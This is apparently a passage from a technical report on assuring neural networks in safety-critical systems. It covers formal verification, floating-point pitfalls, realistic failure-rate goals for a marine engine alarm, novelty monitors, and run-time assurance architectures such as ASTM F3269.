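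If a verifier proves that a network is robust on 66 per cent of a representative set of test images, an assessor can expect a similar result on new images. That expectation is an estimate from a sample, so assessment is still "necessarily statistical", as Nabney and colleagues put it, even when the evidence consists of proofs. Robustness does not imply accuracy, since a network that labels every image "runway" is perfectly robust.

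It would be more useful to prove that a network recognises a runway in every image that contains one. But nobody can write "contains a runway" as a formula over pixels, so developers have to specify it mainly through examples, as they do with pedestrians.

One way around this is to put a second network in front of the first. In a set of competition problems about steering an aircraft along a taxiway, a generator network turns four numbers into a camera image for the steering network. Two of the numbers give the aircraft's sideways position and heading error, and the other two represent changes in the surroundings. The property then covers all positions and headings within a range, and nine tools solved all 60 problems. But the proofs cover only images that the generator can produce. If it never produces a wet taxiway at dusk, the proofs give no assurance about one, so the assessor again has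 to ask whether the data represent the conditions of use.

The sentence classifiers have a similar difficulty. Each sentence and several rewordings of it become points described by 30 numbers, and the verifier must show that the network gives the same answer throughout the smallest box containing them. α,β-CROWN proved this for 418 boxes and found counterexamples in 662. A counterexample is a point in the box that may not correspond to any real sentence, and a rewording that nobody thought of may lie outside the box.

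A proof about a trained network may not hold for the deployed version, because most verifiers treat the network's calculations as exact, while the deployed network uses floating-point numbers, which computers round after each operation. In the common 32-bit format, starting from 100,000,000, adding 1 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, but subtracting first gives 1. Two computers can therefore get different outputs from the same weights and inputs if they add numbers in different orders.

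Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that floating-point error can make a proof false. They dimmed a photograph until an exact verifier could only just prove the network robust to small changes in it. They then took the permitted image that came closest to changing the network's answer, and made tiny random alterations to it until the running network's answer changed. They found images that contradicted the verifier's result for each of several ways of running the same network.

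These failures came from a deliberate search at the edge of what the verifier accepted, and Jia and Rinard had altered the brightness of the starting photographs. However, *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports similar failures around unaltered test images. An engineer worried about accidents rather than attacks might accept a proof with a margin much larger than any rounding error, as long as she can calculate how large that error could be.

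The competition's organisers could not fully resolve the problem either. Under a rule they introduced in 2026, a counterexample that satisfies the output condition only to within 0.0001 earns full marks but does not overrule another tool's proof. Two tools can therefore receive full marks for opposite answers.

Some verifiers, including PyRAT, can take rounding into account. Networks that compute with whole numbers avoid floating-point errors, but *Getting a-Round Guarantees* notes that verifiers designed for floating-point networks do not necessarily work for them. A maker that rounds its network's weights to 8 bits should therefore repeat its proofs on the rounded network.

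### Common formats and checkable proofs

The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (August 2023), provides a method for selecting, applying and managing formal methods to prove robustness properties. It can help two makers carry out comparable activities, but their proofs are comparable only if they also choose similar input regions. A proof for sensor errors of up to 1 °C is much weaker than one for errors of up to 5 °C, and the right range depends on the sensor.

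Common file formats may be the more practical contribution. The competition uses ONNX files for networks and VNN-LIB files for properties, so an assessor can run the same problem on two independently written tools. If the results conflict, at least one is wrong. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), participants also chose their tools' settings before the organisers published the final problems, to keep the comparison fair.

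The first version of VNN-LIB had no precise syntax, and tools interpreted files in slightly different ways. Version 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and can express properties that involve several networks. An engine maker could use it to ask whether the 8-bit network's prediction ever differs from the original's by more than 1 °C. This question can be stated precisely without a formula for the true temperature.

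Even with a common format and a second tool, a particular proof may be wrong, since both tools may share a mistake. A proof certificate would provide stronger evidence. It records the steps of the proof so that a separate, much simpler program can check them, and the assessor then has to trust only the checker. Certificates would matter even more for tools written largely by AI, whose developers may know the code less well. The competition does not yet require certificates, but Ladner and colleagues describe requiring them as a long-term goal.

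### How much of the assurance proof can carry

Researchers who develop verifiers tend to expect a lot from proof. Katz and colleagues argued that people cannot reason by hand about large networks, and that simulation cannot rule out faults. Ladner and colleagues consider formal guarantees "essential for certification and reliability" in safety-critical uses, but call neural network verification an open problem.

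Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment manufacturer, contributed the networks that predict the remaining life of aircraft parts. It considers checks of correctness and robustness a crucial step in showing that a network has no unintended functions. Such checks could partly make up for engineers' inability to trace weights back to requirements. One type of property is monotonicity, which means that shifting certain readings steadily in one direction never reverses the trend in the prediction. Seven tools solved all 62 problems in this set, proving 45 properties and finding counterexamples to the other 17. The counterexamples may be as useful to the manufacturer as the proofs, because each one is a specific input to investigate.

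One reason to rely mainly on statistics is that networks are often used for problems that are hard to specify. Nabney and colleagues recommended them for problems that are complex, poorly understood and imprecise, such as understanding speech or reading handwriting. Engineers who could write down the correct output for every input would often not need a network. Littlewood and Strigini were concerned that a proof about conventional software applies only to a formal description of the world. That concern is more serious where such a description hardly exists.

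ACAS Xu is unusually well suited to proof because its networks were a compressed replacement for a table that already contained the intended advice, and that advice depended on only a few physical quantities. The marine engine network also has few inputs, so its maker could probably prove that its predictions stay within physical limits and respond sensibly to each reading. But the maker has no table of future exhaust temperatures, so it can check the accuracy of the predictions only by comparing them with temperatures measured on a running engine.

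## What a realistic verification goal contains

A verification goal for the marine engine network has to combine proof and measurement, and the maker must decide how much of each is enough. Four goals are obvious candidates.

### Four candidate goals

**Full correctness** would mean that the system gives the right output for every permitted input. To show this, the maker would need a complete specification and a proof covering the network, the surrounding software and the computer's rounding. But engineers mostly use learned models where they cannot write such a specification, as Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) also observe in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*. Requiring full correctness would therefore rule out networks for the tasks that need them most. It may also be more than the user needs, since the engine network is allowed one inaccurate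 prediction in 100.

In 1997, Nabney and colleagues set the goal of effectiveness comparable to conventional software. This goal concerns how well assessors can check a system, not how safe the system is. Researchers could test it by planting 100 faults in conventional programs and 100 in learned systems that do similar jobs, then counting how many the assessors find in each. But the counts would be hard to compare because a coding error is so different from a gap in the training data. Even if the assessors found 60 per cent of both, they might just be equally poor at finding each kind.

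Comparability works better for outcomes. In its September paper for aviation authorities, EASA says that introducing AI "cannot lower safety expectations". On that view, the permitted rate of missed overheatings is the same whether the warning comes from a network or from equations.

**A lower failure rate than the person or system replaced** is the candidate closest to validation, because it concerns whether people would be better off. The evidence would be failure rates for both, measured under the same conditions. Collecting it is feasible when errors are common. If specialists miss 10 per cent of cases and a network misses 8 per cent, testing each on about 3,200 cases gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Road testing alone cannot feasibly provide this evidence for self-driving cars, as Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022)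 also point out in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*.

Comparing a car's accident rate with that of human drivers can also mislead if they drive in different conditions. Suppose people have 0.5 accidents per million kilometres in dry weather and 3 in rain, and do 80 per cent of their driving in the dry. Their average is 1. A car that drives only in the dry and has 0.8 accidents per million kilometres beats that average, but it is more dangerous than people driving in the same weather. The maker also has to say whether it is comparing the car with the average driver or with a sober and attentive one.

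**A bounded failure rate in a stated operating domain** is a claim that independent tests can support or refute. However, the result is only as reliable as the test sample, testing cannot confirm the lowest failure rates, and a good average can hide poor performance in some conditions. Meeting the limit also does not show that the limit was right, although comparison with human performance is a sensible way to choose one. This is still the most realistic of the four goals, provided that the maker adds further parts to the goal to address these weaknesses.

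### A bounded goal for the marine engine

Written out in full, the engine maker's goal might have six parts:

1. **Function and domain.** The network warns the crew ten minutes before the exhaust overheats, at loads from 30 to 100 per cent, in seawater from 0 to 32 °C and with two named fuels.
2. **Failure rate.** With 95 per cent confidence, it misses no more than one overheating in 1,000. It gives no more than one false warning a month.
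3. **Proved properties.** Every predicted temperature is between 0 and 700 °C, and rounding the weights to 8 bits never changes a prediction by more than 1 °C.
4. **Monitoring.** The system flags readings that are unlike the training data.
5. **Fallback.** A separate alarm sounds at a fixed temperature, whatever the network predicts.
6. **Expiry.** The claim lapses if the maker retrains the network, if the owner changes a sensor or the fuel, or if the monitor flags far more readings than it did in testing.

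The domain's limits are useful only if someone on the ship can tell when the engine is outside them. Instruments can measure load and seawater temperature, but the crew may have to enter the fuel type by hand. In that case, the maker should consider what happens if they forget. EASA suggests that authorities also ask applicants what the system should not be used for.

The limit on false warnings is essential, because a network that warned continuously would never miss an overheating. Establishing the limit on misses takes about 3,000 overheatings without a miss, by the 3/n rule. If only 300 of them occurred with the second fuel, the maker has only shown a limit of 1 in 100 for that fuel. It can either test more or state the weaker limit.

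A measured miss rate of 1 in 1,000 cases does not restrict what the network predicts in the one it misses. A proved output range limits how extreme any prediction can be, but it does not reduce the miss rate, because a prediction of 400 °C is within the range even when the exhaust is about to reach 550 °C.

### Novelty detection and error bars in use

Monitoring for unfamiliar inputs is older than the Aston project. In *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994), Bishop identified inputs that differ significantly from the training data as an important source of errors. He described a procedure for measuring how novel an input is and demonstrated it on a system that monitored oil flow in pipelines.

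One way to measure novelty is to estimate how densely the training examples lie around a new reading x:

p(x) = (1/N) Σₙ k(x − xₙ)

Here k is a smooth bump that is highest at zero, so each of the N training examples xₙ adds a lot to p(x) if it is close to x and almost nothing if it is far away. The monitor flags the reading if p(x) falls below a threshold. If all the training data came from an engine running between half and full load, a reading at a tenth of full load would have a density near zero. Fischer warned that this method becomes difficult to use with many inputs. An alternative is a mixture model, which describes the data with far fewer bumps than there are examples.

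The threshold is a compromise. If the maker sets it so that the monitor flags 1 per cent of ordinary readings, an engine that supplies one reading a second will produce 36 false flags an hour, and the crew will soon ignore them. If the maker sets it to flag fewer ordinary readings, more unfamiliar ones will go unnoticed.

Nabney and colleagues recommended monitoring novelty in all safety-critical applications, and saw it as a way to test during operation the assumption that the engine has not changed. Novelty monitoring alone would not reveal worn injectors, for example, but they also advised checking the accuracy of the outputs. This is easy on the engine because the true temperature is known ten minutes after each prediction.

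Error bars can serve a similar purpose. Nabney and colleagues cite work showing that Bayesian error bars, which allow for uncertainty about the weights, are related to the density of the training data. Wide error bars can therefore be a sign of a novel input. Fischer set out four ways to calculate error bars. In one, engineers train a second network to predict the first network's squared error, then double the square root of that prediction to get a 95 per cent interval. But the second network has learned from the same examples, so its estimate may be just as unreliable where examples are scarce.

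None of the four methods accounted for every source of error. All of them assumed that the training data had no missing values, excessive noise or contradictory examples, and Fischer expected developers to deal with these problems beforehand. He still concluded that a failure probability calculated from error bars was better founded than the estimates for traditional software. This conclusion was premature, because he had not yet tried the calculation on an industrial system and Questar's error bars had already proved unreliable on new data.

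For classification, Fischer described a "reject option". If the most probable class scores below a threshold, the system makes no decision and passes the case to a person. Researchers still use much the same method as a baseline for newer detectors. It can miss bad predictions because networks are often very confident when they are wrong.

### What current monitors miss

Dario and colleagues divide today's monitors into three types by what they check for. For a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft's camera, the first type checks that the aircraft is within the operating domain, for example that visibility is good enough. The second checks for images that are within the domain but unlike the training data, such as a runway with unusual markings. The third checks for signs that the network is wrong about the current image, even if that image is ordinary.

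Developers often detect unfamiliar data as a substitute for detecting errors, but Dario and colleagues stress that this is a rough substitute at best. A network may handle an unfamiliar image well and fail on a familiar one. Suppose 100 of 1,000 images are unfamiliar, and the network makes ten errors on these and ten on the other 900. A perfect detector of unfamiliar images would catch only half the errors and would also reject 90 correct answers.

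An assessor needs more than a monitor's score at recognising unfamiliar data. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) proposes three measures based on the network's own errors. Safety gain is the improvement in safety from the monitor, residual hazard is the danger that remains, and availability cost is the useful service lost when the monitor intervenes.

Dario and colleagues find that no single type of monitor covers every threat to a learned system. A monitor of the operating domain may miss failures that occur within that domain, and some failures have causes that cannot be detected from the input. They therefore treat the three types as complementary, and use runway detection to show how developers can compare them with common safety measures. Most existing detectors were designed for networks that classify a whole image, and very few exist so far for the more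 complex task of finding an object in one, such as a runway.

If the monitor is itself a learned system, it also needs to be verified. *Learning-Based Error Detection System for Advanced Vehicle Instrument Cluster Rendering* (2024) describes two ways to monitor the warning lights on a car's digital dashboard. A monitor that uses a checksum, a number calculated from the pixels, can be proved to detect every single-pixel error, but it restricts what the dashboard can display. A learned monitor allows the desired display but makes it harder to show that the whole system is safe, so the researchers had to search for corrupted images that their monitor would accept.

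### Run-time assurance

Engineers can also leave the network unverified and limit its effects on the system, an approach called run-time assurance. A conventional monitor watches the system while it operates and, if necessary, hands control from the network to a simpler backup. Control engineers proposed a version called the "simplex architecture" in 1998. The standards body ASTM published a standard for unmanned aircraft, F3269, in 2017. The current edition is *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021).

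In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain the design, based on a draft of that edition. The network is the "complex function", which does not have to meet the usual level of verification. An input manager checks the data that the other parts rely on. A safety monitor compares the aircraft's or the network's behaviour with fixed limits, and a switch transfers control to a recovery function if the behaviour crosses them. These protective parts must all meet the assurance level that the network's job would require. If the job is safety-critical enough to require Level A, the monitor, the switch and the recovery function must all be Level A.

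The monitor has to act early enough for the recovery to work. Suppose a taxiing aircraft drifts sideways at half a metre a second and takes six seconds to stop. It may drift 3 metres before it stops. If the monitor's estimate of the aircraft's position can be wrong by 1 metre, the monitor has to intervene when the aircraft appears to be 4 metres from the edge of the taxiway.

Developers also have to check, for every condition in which they want to use the network, that a monitor can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, they must add it or prohibit operation in that condition. The recovery function may perform less well than the network, but it has to be safe wherever the network operates, so it helps to define the operating domain.

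This approach can provide much stronger evidence than tests of the network, because engineers can verify the protective parts with conventional methods. But it needs a safe state that a simple system can reach. A taxiing aircraft can stop, but shutting down a ship's engine in a storm may be more dangerous than letting it run hot. In a German feasibility study of unmanned cargo flights, the system would keep the aircraft away from populated areas by ending the flight if it left its permitted area. ASTM acknowledges that the design will not suit every use.

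It must also be possible to build a monitor that is simpler than the network. Cofer (2020) raised this as an open question in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*. Dario and colleagues see no straightforward alternative to a neural network for many image tasks, so a conventional monitor would have to use other sensors.

### Measuring the catch rate

Suppose a network fails once in 1,000 demands and a monitor catches 99 per cent of the failures. The system then fails at a rate of

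1/1,000 × (1 − 0.99) = 1/100,000

If the monitor catches only 80 per cent, the rate is 20 times as high, at 1 in 5,000 instead of 1 in 100,000. On the IEC 61508 scale for systems that act on demand, the lower rate is within the limit for SIL 4, the strictest level, but the higher rate meets only the limit for SIL 3.

A monitor's catch rate depends on which failures the network produces. For this reason, Terrosi and colleagues call it an "illusory" solution to measure the rate once and multiply it by the failure rate of each new network. The table shows an original network and two possible results of retraining it, assuming that the monitor always catches easy failures and always misses hard ones.

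| Per 100,000 demands | Original network | Retrained, result A | Retrained, result B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy failures, all caught | 99 | 4 | 3 |
| Hard failures, all missed | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Network's failure rate | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Monitor's catch rate | 99 per cent | 80 per cent | 60 per cent |
| System's failure rate | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 50,000 |

The monitor is the same in all three cases. In result A, the network fails 20 times less often than before, but the system is no safer. A maker that still assumed a catch rate of 99 per cent would claim one failure in 2 million demands, which is 20 times too optimistic. In result B, the network has improved, but the system is twice as dangerous.

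Terrosi and colleagues looked for this effect in a simulated car driven by a neural network, with a separate monitor that triggered emergency braking based on laser distance measurements. They saved the network at several stages of training and tested each version in the same situations without the monitor. They then replayed each drive that had ended in a crash, letting the monitor brake during the last two seconds. The catch rate was the share of these crashes that the monitor prevented.

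The experiment showed that further training could make the monitor less effective. It could even make the car as a whole less safe while making the network's own driving safer. The car and its network were primitive, so this shows that the effect is possible, not that it is common. The experiment also left out accidents caused by unnecessary braking, another way a monitor can make a car more dangerous.

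This finding conflicts with one of the benefits ASTM claims for F3269, that run-time assurance lets developers upgrade the unverified function with little change to the approval. That claim is reasonable if the developers have shown that the monitor and the backup keep the aircraft safe whatever the network does, because the catch rate then does not depend on the network. If the monitor is known to miss some dangerous situations, a new network may produce more of those situations, so the developers should measure the catch rate again.

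Measuring a monitor's miss rate can take a lot of testing. By the 3/n rule, showing that the monitor misses no more than 1 per cent of the network's failures takes about 300 independent failures, and the monitor must catch all of them. A network that fails once in 1,000 demands needs about 300,000 demands to produce that many failures. Testing the whole system directly for a limit of 1 failure in 100,000 demands also takes about 300,000 demands, so in ordinary use measuring the monitor separately doesn't reduce the amount of testing.

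The maker can save time by producing failures faster, for example in a simulator or by deliberately supplying bad readings. It must then argue that these failures resemble the ones the network would produce in service. If the maker produces only failures that are easy to recognise, it will measure a catch rate of 99 per cent for a monitor that may achieve only 80 per cent at sea.

### Two documented trials

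Collins Aerospace tried run-time assurance on a network that guides a taxiing aircraft. The demonstration was based on Boeing's Deep Taxi platform, according to the research programme's website, Assured Autonomy. The network used camera images to estimate how far the aircraft was from the centreline. Cofer says the main safety claim is that the aircraft stays on the runway or taxiway and makes as few unnecessary stops as possible.

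Three conventional monitors estimated the position independently of the network. One used satellite navigation, one detected the painted line with an ordinary image-processing program, and one added up the aircraft's accelerations. The system relied on whichever monitor had the highest confidence and could order the aircraft to slow down or stop. Slowing down shortened the stopping distance and gave the estimates time to improve, so the aircraft stopped less often. The engineers used formal specifications to generate the software that selected the monitor and gave the orders, with a proof that the software was correct.

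To simulate unexpected behaviour, Cofer and colleagues ran a network trained only on morning images at four in the afternoon, and one trained on afternoon images at noon. The monitors intervened in both cases. They offered these runs, the proof and a structured assurance argument as evidence, but no regulator had to decide whether it was sufficient, and they did not report what share of failures the monitors caught. The runs show that the design can contain a badly trained network, but a well-trained one would fail less often and perhaps in ways that are harder to notice.

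In the other case, Nagarajan and colleagues describe an experimental aircraft that had been flying for two decades with a controller that includes a neural network. The network learns the differences between the designers' model of the aircraft and its actual behaviour. A human safety pilot acts as the recovery function and takes over if anything goes wrong. The claim is only that the pilot can contain the network's mistakes. That is enough for test flights, but it would not be for routine flights out of the pilot's sight, where the pilot might notice a problem too late.

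EASA's 2024 guidance also uses learned systems as worked examples, including a visual landing system from Daedalean and an automatic taxiing system from Boeing. EASA applied its guidelines to these systems only in part, and uses them to check that developers can meet its objectives. Including a system does not mean EASA has approved it.

### When the evidence lapses

A measured failure rate applies only to the weights, computer and sensors that were tested. The maker should list in advance the changes that would invalidate the claimed rate, and should always include retraining. A predetermined change control plan, like those the FDA approves, can specify which new tests would make the claim valid again.

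*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) warns that a monitor can become out of date as sensors degrade or the surroundings change. To detect this, the maker can set a limit on the number of readings the monitor flags. If it flagged 1 per cent of readings during testing, 1,000 readings taken an hour apart should produce about ten flags. Chance alone would produce more than 20 only about once in 600 such periods, provided the readings are independent. If the count exceeded a limit of 20, the crew could rely on the fixed-temperature alarm until the maker had found the cause.

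The evidence also includes the people who operate the system. If the crew is the fallback, the claim depends on them being awake, trained and able to respond in time. EASA notes that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". If a shipowner halves the number of engineers on watch, the claim may no longer hold, even if the software is unchanged.

### What projects can share

A bounded goal can have the same six parts in every project, although much of the content has to differ.

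| Part of the goal | Can be common to all projects | Must be argued for each project |
|---|---|---|
| Function and domain | The questions that the maker must answer | The function, the limits and whether they suit the users |
| Failure rate | The formula for confidence and the rules for keeping test data separate | What counts as a failure, how many are tolerable and whether the test data are representative |
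| Proved properties | File formats and independent checks of proofs | Which properties matter and over what range of inputs |
| Monitoring | Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost | The threshold and the catch rate on this network's failures |
| Fallback | The arrangement of monitor, switch and backup, and how strictly to verify them | What the safe state is and whether the system can reach it in time |
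| Expiry | Events that always require a review, such as retraining | Numerical limits for changes in service |

EASA similarly suggests that authorities in Asia and the Pacific develop common questions, terminology and expectations about evidence.

Projects of the same kind can share more. A body such as Lloyd's Register could define what counts as a missed overheating for all marine exhaust alarms, set the tolerable rate of misses and keep a collection of recorded engine failures for testing. Each maker would still have to show that the collection represents its own engine and measure how many of its network's failures the monitor catches.
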